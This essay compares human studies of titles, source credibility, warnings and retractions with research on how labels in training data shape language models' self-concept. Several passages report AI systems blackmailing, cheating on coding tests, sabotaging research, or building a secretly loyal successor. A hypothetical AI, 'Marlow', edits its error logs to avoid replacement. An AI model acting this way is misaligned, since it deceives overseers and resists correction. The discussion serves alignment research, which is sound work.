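Bransford and Johnson (1972) wrote passages that are grammatical but baffling to anyone who doesn't know the subject. One, about washing clothes, describes arranging things into groups, going somewhere else if you lack the facilities, and not doing too many at once. People who were told the subject before hearing the passage recalled about twice as much of it as people who were never told. Those who were told just afterwards did no better than those who were never told.

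The timing suggests that the title helped people take the passage in. Using the same materials, Alba, Alexander and colleagues (1981) confirmed in *The role of context in the encoding of information* that a title improved comprehension and recall. But the title had no effect on whether people could recognize material from the passage, so much of it had apparently entered memory without the title's help.

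These results are compatible if the title helps people connect the sentences. Without it, people may store the sentences in memory without connecting them, so that remembering one doesn't lead to the next. A title given afterwards comes too late to help them make those connections. The effect is likely to be much smaller with ordinary text, since most articles reveal their subject in the first sentence or two.

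### Reading as a burglar or a home buyer

A preface can also affect what people can recall later. Anderson and Pichert (1977), in *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective*, gave 39 students a 373-word story about two boys who skip school and go to one boy's house. Some students read it from a burglar's point of view, and the others from a home buyer's. The story mentions a colour television and a coin collection, which matter to a burglar, and a leaky roof and a damp basement, which matter to a buyer.

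After a 12-minute vocabulary test, the students wrote down as much of the story as they could. Each group remembered more of the details that suited its role. The students then spent five minutes on another task and tried again, half of them after switching roles. Those who switched recalled an additional 7.1% of the newly important details, while those who kept their role recalled 2.9% less of the details still unimportant to them.

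The story contained only 13 to 15 details of each kind, so the gain was about one detail per person. But the students had finished reading before they switched, so the new role can't have changed what they took in. In a second experiment, all 16 students switched roles. They gained 10% of the newly important details and lost 21% of those that no longer mattered.

When asked in interviews whether they had remembered the extra details all along without writing them down, nine of the twelve students who answered insisted that they had written everything they could remember. One student described mentally searching the upstairs rooms for faults and then remembering the damp basement. People aren't always reliable about how their own memory works, but these accounts fit the idea that a role gives people a plan for searching it. The role also guided their reading, since all twelve students who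 gave a clear answer said they had looked out for relevant details.

The result has held up only over short periods. Baillet and Keenan (1986), in *The role of encoding and retrieval processes in the recall of text*, repeated the experiment with three stories. Switching roles changed what people recalled if they switched straight away, but not if they switched a week later. After a week, they still remembered more of what suited the role they had taken while reading.

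### Oppenheimer and Pravda

Titles and roles affect what people notice and remember, while a source's name also affects what they accept. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four disputed topics, including whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article had a version for and a version against, and each version appeared under either a trusted or a distrusted name. The submarine article carried the name of either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated as trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated as trustworthy.

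The researchers tested the students on the facts in the articles and asked for their opinions, both immediately and four weeks later. The main analysis covers 61 students who attended every session. In the table, net change is the percentage of cases in which a student's opinion moved towards the article's position, minus the percentage in which it moved away. The four-week opinion figures are the sum of the immediate change and the later change.

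| Measure | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Facts correct, immediately | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Facts correct, after four weeks | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| Net change of opinion, immediately | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net change of opinion, after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |

Students learned the facts equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, which roughly fits the indifference view. At first, though, they were far more willing to adopt a trusted source's opinion. Hovland and Weiss describe the reaction to distrusted sources as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen.

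The growth is an example of the sleeper effect, which Hovland and two colleagues named in 1949. They had found that an army film changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. Their first explanation was that people remember the message and forget who sent it. But after four weeks, more than half of the Yale students could still name the source when asked. Hovland and Weiss therefore concluded that the effect can occur even when people remember the source, as long as they no longer think of *Pravda* when they think about submarines.

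The experiment was small, and it didn't test a prefix, because the source's name came at the end of each article.

### Labels before and after the message

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the growth in agreement. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) calls the sleeper effect "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". In the paper's long series of experiments, the effect appeared mostly when people learned about the source after reading the message.

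In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. They measured changes in agreement in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. A change of 0.2 is usually considered small. Between the first test and the last, agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by a little over 0.2, while agreement with messages that came with a reason to doubt them rose by 0.08. But people who had read no message also moved by 0.08 on average, so the messages did not explain the overall rise.

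Real growth occurred only when people got the reason for doubt after the message, and it was clear only when they also had some reason or opportunity to think about it carefully.

| Condition | Doubt raised before the message | Doubt raised after the message |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the message more than once | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| The topic mattered to them personally | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| They already knew a lot about it | 0.02 | 0.25 |

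One experiment in the series by Pratkanis and colleagues offers the most useful comparison for prefixes. Readers saw a message arguing against a four-day working week, along with a notice that said the message was false and tried to make them resist it. When the notice came last, agreement with the message later rose by 0.23 for a short message and 0.30 for a long one. When the notice came first, agreement changed by −0.08, indistinguishable from no change.

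The likely reason is that people who expect a message to be unreliable read it less attentively or more suspiciously. Those who learn that it is unreliable only after reading have already absorbed the arguments and can only reject them on reflection, and the effect of this rejection seems to fade faster than that of the arguments. In the few data sets that measured whether people remembered the reason for doubt, the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people did.

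Kumkale and Albarracín also found a larger rise where the label had initially cancelled the message's effect. Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, because the initial effect and the later rise are both calculated from the same first test. A group that scored low on that test by chance would tend to score higher later, even if nobody had changed their mind. The studies were also small, with a typical labelled group of 27 people.

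The messages persuaded people somewhat even when a label gave them a reason for doubt. Immediately after reading, these people agreed with the message 0.19 more than people who hadn't read it, and the difference was about 0.3 at the later test. This matters more in practice than the sleeper effect, because labelling a message as dubious didn't make it harmless even on the first day.

*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same reasoning to warnings on fake news. A reader might reject a story marked "disputed", then see it again on another site without the warning. If the reader remembers the story but no longer connects the warning with it, the story could seem true.

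### A retraction that doesn't undo the claim

A retraction is another label that comes after the claim. People often keep relying on a claim after reading its retraction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested whether the effect depends on when readers learn about the sources.

The 435 participants read a news report about a waterworks that stopped taking water from a river full of dead fish. One man blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and another later said there was no evidence of this. The researchers described each man as either a journalist with a record of accuracy or a blogger who had spread incorrect information. Half of the participants read this description just before the man's statement. The others read it only after they had read the statement and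 answered questions about what they thought was going on. All then spent 45 minutes on other tasks before the researchers tested their beliefs.

When readers knew about the sources in advance, they believed the accusation more if the accuser was credible and less if the man who retracted it was credible, and the two effects were about equally large. When readers found out only afterwards, neither man's credibility made a measurable difference. Until then, they had treated the unknown accuser much like a credible one.

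This is good evidence that a source label works mainly while people are reading. But it comes from a single story, and the questions encouraged readers to commit to an interpretation before they saw the late label. A label in the next sentence might have worked better. The late label may also have had an effect that wore off during the 45-minute delay.

### Warnings and fiction

Knowing in advance that a statement is false doesn't always protect a reader from it. Gilbert and colleagues argued in the early 1990s that understanding a statement involves briefly accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a second, more effortful step. In one experiment, people read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red, and then recommended a prison term. Some were distracted by having to watch for certain numbers as they read. They recommended terms nearly twice as long when the false statements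 made the crime sound worse as when they made it sound milder. The false statements hardly affected the terms recommended by the other readers.

The strong version of this theory has not held up well. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) found no such bias for statements that are informative when false, such as "this person is patient", unlike "this person walks barefoot to work", whose falsity tells you almost nothing. It is safer to conclude that a busy reader can sometimes fail to use a label in plain view.

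Warnings work better when they are specific. In an experiment by Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), people who were given a detailed explanation of the continued influence effect before reading a report relied less on a claim that the report later retracted. A general reminder that news reports can contain errors did less, and even the detailed warning didn't eliminate the effect.

Marsh and colleagues found that people who read short stories containing factual errors later gave some of those errors as answers in a general knowledge quiz, even though everyone knows that stories are made up. In a follow-up, Marsh and Fazio (2006) warned readers that the stories contained errors, but this made no difference. Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error did help, although they still learned some of the errors. A warning at the top of a story evidently does little unless the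 reader keeps applying it to each sentence.

Psychologists also study "inoculation", in which people read a message that prepares them for misinformation. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* gave people such a message, then showed them a misleading petition about climate science either immediately or about 10 or 30 days later. It cites earlier work in which the protection had not weakened significantly after a week. Despite the name, this method is quite unlike inoculation prompting, because it prepares people to resist the misinformation.

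### Direct comparisons with models

The few studies that compare people with models directly have mostly tested what models do with text in a prompt. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes an experiment by Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), who gave seven human memory tasks to GPT-4 and two smaller models. One task uses lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", that tend to make people falsely remember a word like "sleep". GPT-4 recognized every word on the lists and falsely recognized only 11% of the related words that weren't on them. People also recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but GPT-4 did not. However, a model still has access to its prompt while it answers, so these tasks are more like testing someone who has the list in front of them.

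A better comparison is the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to judge a statement as truer when they have seen it before. According to *CogBias*, the effect averages about half a standard deviation and occurs even for statements that people know are false. One possible explanation is that people remember a statement but forget where they saw it. *The Trajectory of Truth* points out that the effect should then grow as memory of the source fades. In that study it shrank over time instead, which suggests that forgetting the source isn't the main cause.

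Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether four small models share the human tendency to believe repeated statements. The models gave 336,000 ratings of how true, important, positive and interesting statements in simulated social media feeds were. Gemma 3 rated repeated statements as truer, without a matching rise in its other ratings. Qwen 2.5 rated them higher on everything, while GPT-5-nano rated them as slightly less true. Llama 3.1 rated them as slightly truer but lower in other respects. Models evidently differ in how they respond to repetition in a prompt, so it would be a mistake to assume that they share the human bias.

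How credible a text looks can also affect a model's answers. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) presented false information in the style of a tweet, a blog, a news report or a research paper. The more credible the style, the less accurate the models' later answers were, and the styles ranked in the same order for all three models. The researchers liken this to human behaviour. However, they changed the wording of the passage itself. Slocum and colleagues later found that naming famous institutions in training documents made no difference to what a model believed.

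### What readers and models have in common

A title before an obscure passage and a web address before a web page seem to help organize what follows. A reader without the title recognizes the material but recalls little of it. Similarly, the MeCo model trained only with addresses seemed to have learned information that it couldn't use on some tests until after further training on plain text.

The mechanisms must differ between people and models, though. A title helps a human reader because it is meaningful and comes before the passage. For models, random strings worked as well as real domain names, and some labels worked as well after the text as before it. A model can learn what a string goes with by seeing it on many pages, which someone reading a single passage about laundry can't do.

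The burglar experiment has a closer counterpart in language models. In both people and models, information can be present yet seem missing until someone asks the right question. Jang and colleagues' model, for example, could name a capital in response to one form of prompt but not another. The evidence from models is cleaner in one respect, because researchers can give any number of prompts to identical copies of a model, whereas a person's first attempt to remember a story affects the second. The comparison gives only limited support to the idea that models store unreliable claims but don't retrieve them, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues found little sign of this with their probes.

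At first glance, the sleeper effect seems to describe what happened when Slocum and colleagues put warnings on false documents. The model could interpret the warning when asked about it, but after training it still treated the more plausible claims as true. A student who rejects *Pravda*'s article in class but partly accepts it a month later seems to do the same.

But the warnings in the model experiment came before the text, and in people a label placed before a message doesn't usually produce a sleeper effect. Marsh and Fazio's readers are a better match, because they were also warned in advance and still learned the errors. The match is imperfect, because those readers had to find the errors themselves, while the longer notice in the model experiment identified what was false.

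Human readers go along with a story they know is invented, and they still pick up false facts from it. Pretending seems to have protected Slocum and colleagues' model better than it protects them, at least when the model trained on conversations, though again its instructions specified which account was false.

### Where the comparison fails

A person can reject a claim while reading it. The Yale students, for example, learned what *Pravda*'s article said and mostly kept their own opinions. Ordinary training has no step in which the model examines each claim and decides whether to accept it, even on the trust view, where a source's record affects how much a model learns. If Gilbert's theory were right about people, a model in training would be like a reader who accepts each claim on understanding it and never goes on to reassess it.

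People can also remember when and where they read something, which sometimes lets them correct themselves. Hovland and Weiss expected that reminding people of the source would make the sleeper effect disappear, and Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated that agreement with the distrusted source rose by 0.11 without a reminder and fell by 0.21 with one. Neither change was statistically clear on its own, but the directions are consistent with the reminder bringing the doubt back.

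Telling Slocum and colleagues' models that their training had included something false had much less effect, at least for the more plausible claims. Models retain some information about when they learned something, but that is far less than remembering an article and the name printed under it.

In people, source amnesia means losing track of where a memory came from. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) applies the term to cases like one in which Llama 2, asked for a citation, invented an article and summarized it. The term can mislead when applied to models because much of the text in an ordinary training set has no source label, so the model often had no source to forget.

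Finally, people can judge a passage by what they know about its source. A student in 1951 knew that *Pravda* was the newspaper of a government with an interest in how Americans saw atomic submarines, and could distrust the article for that reason without checking its claims. In the waterworks experiment, 30 words about a blogger changed what people believed, whereas in the alias experiment the model learned how reliable each tag was from a thousand definitions. A model may also have read a great deal about *Pravda*, but there is little evidence so far that this knowledge affects how much it learns from a passage with that name on it.

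## What this means for how a model sees itself

Training data contains a lot of text about AI systems, from research papers to science fiction about machines that deceive their makers. Some of it could shape a model's self-concept, meaning what the model says and assumes about what it is and how it acts. This use of the term doesn't imply that the model experiences anything. A prefix can matter here only if such descriptions change how a model acts.

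### Acting on a description

A language model can sometimes act on a description of a chatbot that it read in training, even without examples of the behavior. Berglund and colleagues finetuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, with no examples of their replies. One chatbot, Pangolin, replied in German, another gave a country's international calling code, and a third always answered incorrectly. When the prompt named a chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model behaved as described 17% of the time, up from 2% before finetuning. When the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for instance by its maker, the best model did so 9% of the time. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, so the difficulty was in acting on them.

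Rewards made a description much more influential. In another experiment, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters wrote film reviews as Pangolin, earning up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 more for writing in German. The prompt didn't mention German. A model already trained on text about Pangolin soon found the bonus, while a model without that training never did. After 500 training steps, the first model wrote in German 88% of the time. It also tended to answer in German afterwards when the prompt named other chatbots.

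In all these tests, the prompt specified the model's role. Berglund and colleagues distinguish knowing facts about a system from knowing that one is that system, which they call self-locating knowledge. They imagine Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he realizes he might be Brad Pitt. A model could likewise learn a lot about deceptive AI systems without applying any of it to itself.

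### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether general talk about AI affects a model when no prompt assigns it a named character. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first read ordinary web text. For the second, a keyword filter removed most text about AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two read ordinary web text plus machine-written documents, such as research papers, news articles and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, and the systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

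The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers wrote the added documents around 2,671 of the questions, which drew on articles and podcasts. They held back the rest, which drew on a textbook, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

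| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% is large, and the textbook questions show that the model hadn't just memorized answers to particular situations. The rise to 51% is much less convincing, because the researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model that guessed would score 50%, and because the documents about bad behaviour had no effect on the textbook questions. Good examples may have taught the model a clear policy where it previously had almost none.

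All four models then went through the same assistant training. When the system prompt instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

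Adding the good examples late in training gave most of the benefit. After assistant training, a model that saw them only in the final 1% of its training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that saw them throughout. The good examples lowered scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and they didn't prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers tested for it. Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers trained each model only once.

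These questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do when someone describes a situation and lists the options. That is close to a self-concept, but it doesn't show what the model does on a real task where nobody lists the options.

### How far the effect reaches

The main attempt to close that gap is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 documents about badly behaved AI. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. The third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training on maths, coding and question answering. They had no safety training, which could have hidden or added to the documents' effect.

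On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. That order didn't hold on more realistic tests. In conversations, including some based on real ChatGPT use that tend to bring out deception, the copy that had read about good AI and the one that had read about bad AI mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third. The first did better on a blackmail scenario, while the second did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. When the copies acted as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

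OpenAI raises the possibility that both sets of documents made alignment a more prominent subject for the models, whatever the AI in them did. The researchers also say that 340 million tokens may be too few. A third, less welcome possibility is that the documents made the models better at recognizing tests.

*Teaching Claude Why*, from Anthropic (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), reports a larger and more lasting effect from training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the character it wants its models to have. A large set of these documents, together with fictional stories about admirable AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in a test scenario that didn't appear in the documents. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

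The two companies' results partly agree, since the copy trained on text about good AI also did better on OpenAI's blackmail test. But they lead to different expectations, for at least two likely reasons. Anthropic's documents discuss Claude's values at length and explain the reasons for them, while OpenAI's show unrelated fictional systems choosing one action or another. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents encouraged too, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers.

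A smaller experiment shows how easily later training can undo such an effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents asserting that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. The first model had also trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence that the document format itself made the difference.

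### One story behind three prefixes

Descriptions of AI can therefore change a model's behaviour, at least on tests close to the descriptions. A prefix might determine which descriptions the model applies to itself. Suppose a story describes an AI system called Marlow that edits its own error logs so that the engineers won't replace it. Researchers train three copies of a model on this story and many like it, mixed with ordinary text. The copies see the same stories, but each story follows the prefix "This is fiction" for the first copy, "This is about other AI systems" for the second and "This is about you" for the third. The loss never covers the prefix. All three copies get the same assistant training. The researchers then put each copy in charge of a server, with an embarrassing mistake in its logs and no prefix in the prompt.

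A forum reference page, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, gives a common hypothesis about what happens next. Depictions of AI create a set of starting expectations, and these influence the self-concept a model settles on, in ways that later training doesn't fully remove. In a much simplified form, the chance that a copy hides its mistake is an average like the one for Ilse Varga:

p(hides it) = w × p(hides it | acts like Marlow) + (1 − w) × p(hides it | acts like an honest assistant)

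Here w is the weight the model gives to Marlow's kind of character when it answers as the assistant. Suppose a character like Marlow hides mistakes 80% of the time and an honest assistant hides them 2% of the time. If w is 10%, the model hides its mistakes about 10% of the time. A prefix could lower this rate in two ways. If the model learned less from the story, so that its Marlow hid mistakes only 20% of the time, the rate would fall to about 4%. If the model learned the story fully but w fell to 1%, the rate would fall to about 3%.

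On the trust view, a prefix changes the 80%. Through implicit meta-learning, a model would learn less from a passage if earlier passages with the same label had seldom helped it predict other text. Events in fiction rarely turn up in news reports or encyclopedias, so the label "fiction" should reduce learning the most. The label "This is about you" would start with no track record. It could gain one if the model also read checkable statements after it, but assistant training comes too late to affect what the model learned from Marlow's story months earlier.

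The confinement view is mainly about w. "Fiction" explains the deception, since stories need villains, so the model has little reason to expect deception elsewhere. "Other AI systems" is a weaker barrier because an assistant is also an AI system. The effect of the third prefix, "about you", is harder to predict. It might protect the model, since inoculation prompts often describe the model itself. But an inoculation prompt gives a temporary reason for the answer that follows, and that reason disappears with the prompt. A statement that Marlow's story describes the model has no such limit. The third copy could turn out fairly honest if the model treats the statement as an instruction, but it should be the worst of the three if the model treats it as information.

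If the speed view is right and prefixes mostly help a model sort what it reads, all three copies should learn the story equally well. The difference between them would come from how closely the final prompt resembles each label. Assistant prompts often begin with "You are", so the third copy would probably have the highest w. Replacing the three labels with random strings should make this difference disappear.

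The indifference view predicts no difference between the copies, because Marlow does the same thing in each. Slocum and colleagues found that their warnings barely weakened belief in plausible claims, and the claim that an AI system would hide its mistakes is quite plausible.

All of this is inference. It follows from the four views and from experiments on other subjects, and the numbers for Marlow are invented.

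### Experiments that come close

None of the three studies by Tice and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic puts the same story after different prefixes, but some evidence supports parts of the Marlow example. The evidence on fiction favours the indifference view. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories in which an AI followed the constitution. The stories weren't about blackmail or sabotage, yet the model became less likely to do such things in tests. Adding about 12,000 stories to a larger set of documents reduced the misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI staying composed in an ordinary difficult conversation.

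A model can evidently pick up behaviour from text that is clearly fictional. That doesn't settle the Marlow case, because the researchers in that study didn't also give the model the same stories presented as fact. Presenting them as fiction may have weakened the effect without removing it. Bad examples may also work differently from good ones, as they did for Tice and colleagues.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) partly tested the difference between "about other systems" and "about you" in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wanted a model to learn the assistant's character during pretraining instead of assembling it afterwards from the many characters in its data. They selected about 10% of the pretraining documents, with half of the selected text harmful and half harmless. At a random point in each document, they inserted a first-person comment, written by another model, that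 judged the preceding text by a constitution. A masked token before each comment marked it as the assistant's. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training data.

In models with 3 billion parameters, adding comments in the assistant's own voice during pretraining reduced misaligned choices in a set of moral dilemmas by 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining, even though the training didn't target those dilemmas. A smaller model trained with third-person comments followed the constitution hardly any better than one trained without comments. So the same kind of judgement had a much larger effect when it was in the assistant's own voice. But changing the voice also changes the comment's words, which adding a prefix wouldn't do.

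Tagging text as the assistant's speech apparently isn't enough to make a model adopt the character behind it. The 18-point gain appeared only when the later assistant training used replies in the same reflective style as the comments. Using the same tag in both stages without matching the style had little effect. When the researchers replaced the tag at test time, the models' values barely changed, although the models became much easier to talk into harmful answers.

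Minder and colleagues also found an effect that could only have come from pretraining. They removed every assistant-training example that cited a given article of the constitution. The finished model still cited that article 21% as often as a model trained on the full set, while a model pretrained without the comments never did.

Their timing results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues. Adding the comments only near the end of pretraining didn't improve choices in the dilemmas, though it did help against attempts to get harmful answers. The studies used different texts and tests, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

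Anthropic has measured something close to self-locating knowledge. After training on documents about Claude, a model gave different answers when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Some of the documents described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, and others described Claude's tendencies or preferences. The gap remained after training on good examples of constitutional answers, and it existed even in Claude Opus 4.5. So a model can learn a description that uses its own name and still not fully apply it to itself. "This is about you" might work better than a name, but it might have the same problem, since the model has to work out who "you" is.

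In one experiment that did change a prefix, researchers from the same group trained a model on answers in which it behaved well, with a system prompt beginning "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals". They report that this prompt reduced misalignment more, but give no figure. The surprise-based explanation of inoculation would predict this, because a scrupulous answer is unexpected after such a prompt and therefore changes the weights more. If so, a prefix that addresses the model as "you" need not make it more like the description, because the effect depends just as much on the text that follows.

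### Proposals for marking text about AI

A developer worried about stories like Marlow's could remove them from the training data, but in Tice and colleagues' experiment this helped less than adding good examples. They point out that the filtered data contains hardly any examples of AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. A model trained on it may not learn why deceiving its developers would be wrong, and it would also be a poor source of advice on the risks of AI.

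Marking the text would keep the knowledge in the training data and is meant to change what the model does with it. Hubinger and colleagues discussed using metadata to shape how a model generalizes from pretraining in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Tice and colleagues suggest adding good examples, putting existing discussion of misaligned AI into a new context, and filtering only especially harmful material. They also ask whether something like inoculation prompting could work during pretraining. Studies of these proposals have so far used synthetic documents and have not marked the ordinary web text that contains most stories about AI.

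Some developers already have part of such a system. A web address often distinguishes a fan-fiction archive from a research laboratory, and StepFun put a line before each document giving its type and source. But neither shows whether the AI in a story resembles the model being trained on it. A dedicated label would also require a classifier that uses little compute to sort billions of pages, and the classifier would make mistakes. If most stories with villains are labeled "fiction", one the classifier missed might look more like a factual report.

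Developers have the opposite aim for documents about a model's intended character, because they want the behaviour to appear in every conversation. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's models use the constitution to write several kinds of training data, including data that helps Claude learn and understand it. Putting the same tag before all such documents could stop the model from bringing up its constitution in unrelated answers, such as those about cooking. But it could also weaken the character, as Nutter and colleagues' tag weakened the trait they wanted. Extending their result to a constitution is a guess, though a reasonable one.

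### Could praise of AI backfire?

A more basic objection is that capable models might learn to discount flattering stories about AI. In *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026), Alexandre Variengien points out that other documents in the training data refer to popular science fiction but not to these stories. A model that recognized the stories as fabricated would have to make sense of its developers' attempt to manage its view of the world. It could draw on a familiar plot from its training data, in which a child raised on a false picture of the world finds out, stops trusting the parents and rebels. A model that identified with that child could be more deceptive than one that had never read the flattering stories. Variengien calls the argument speculative.

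A critic in the comments replied that there is no evidence for it, and that a model with a good starting character seems less likely to resent its training than a model without one. The critic added that developers need not deceive the model, since they could tell it that the stories are synthetic and explain their purpose. Variengien agreed that this would take little effort and be worth doing.

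Such a notice would be a prefix, or close to one, and the critic expected it to make no difference to how well the stories work. Slocum and colleagues' results with warnings support that, but they also make it less likely that the word "fiction" would make Marlow harmless. An honest label leaves a good story's effect intact only if models largely ignore labels, and in that case a protective label on a bad story won't work. Both kinds of label could succeed if models respond to "this character isn't you" but not to "we made this up", though these studies didn't test that.

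In response to the evidence from Slocum and colleagues, Variengien suggests that a model might treat synthetic text differently when there is much more of it, especially if the model is larger and has a more detailed picture of the world. Slocum and colleagues finetuned on about 20 million tokens, and the alias experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues probably used about 2 million, while Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion. This difference is a fair reason not to rely too heavily on the finetuning studies.

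The gap is smaller than it looks from those figures, though. The 11 billion tokens include both good and bad examples, and each model read only about 5.5 billion of them. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from half a billion, and Anthropic's first set of stories had only 14 million. The number of documents per subject differs even less. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 documents about good behaviour for each question, and Slocum and colleagues' models typically began to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000. The biggest difference is in how concentrated the synthetic text was. It made up about 1% of what Tice and colleagues' models read, but half of the documents in the finetuning mixture.

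Another commenter questioned when a model could come to resent the stories. It would have to understand its own situation during pretraining, or remember the documents in detail later. By then it would have read synthetic text written for many other purposes, and might see no reason to single out the stories. Variengien replied that stories about AI interfere with a model's beliefs about the world, unlike synthetic maths problems.

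The results so far show little sign of a backlash. On OpenAI's conversational tests, the copy trained on documents about good AI did at least as well as the copy trained without them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the worry is about models that understand their training better than this one did. Apparent credibility may also matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh say that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective at increasing compassion, but they give no figure with that claim, and it conflicts with Slocum and colleagues' finding.

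### The character behind the prefix

Even if a prefix stopped a model from acting like Marlow in ordinary use, the model could still act like Marlow when the prefix appeared. The closest measured case is the quarantine mode of O'Brien and colleagues. They named the mode with a new token, hoping it would be harder to trigger by accident than an ordinary instruction. Developers can also prevent a model from writing the token, so it can't put itself into the mode.

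When the prompt named the mode in ordinary English, though, the model gave risky advice about as often as the comparison model, which had never read the documents. On broader tests it gave misaligned answers 37% of the time, against 41% for the comparison model. So this prompt removed almost all of the protection, but it left the model no worse than the comparison model. In Dubiński and colleagues' Hitler experiment, by contrast, the training prompt made inoculated models much worse than a model without inoculation.

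Reinforcement learning produced a similar leak. Negating the training prompt, or replacing the token with English synonyms, often still brought out the bad behaviour, though this varied widely between runs. The models also began to use the word "quarantine" unprompted to describe their own state. This is a small change in self-concept, which the researchers did not intend because the model was supposed to be able to leave the mode.

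More documents didn't make the boundary firmer. They had little effect at 10 million tokens, but the model gave risky advice 26% of the time at 300 million and 38% at 1.8 billion. Each document describes bad behaviour and limits it to the special mode, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that when there are many documents, the model learns the description better than the limit. They cite evidence that models have trouble learning negated and conditional statements from documents, but haven't tested whether that is the cause here. If it is, a million stories about Marlow that begin with "This is about other AI systems" could be worse than a thousand.

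The method did no better overall than ordinary inoculation prompting, but it had one good result in reinforcement learning. When training rewarded only dangerous advice, the model that had read about several kinds of bad behaviour stayed well behaved outside the mode in every run. Inoculation prompting, which resembles the changed instruction that MacDiarmid and colleagues used, failed in at least one run.

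A defender of marking can fairly reply that leaving Marlow's story unmarked doesn't get rid of him either. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was falling back on what it had learned to expect of AI systems from its pretraining data, which had no prefix. The model's good character was attached to the name Claude, and changing the name alone weakened it.
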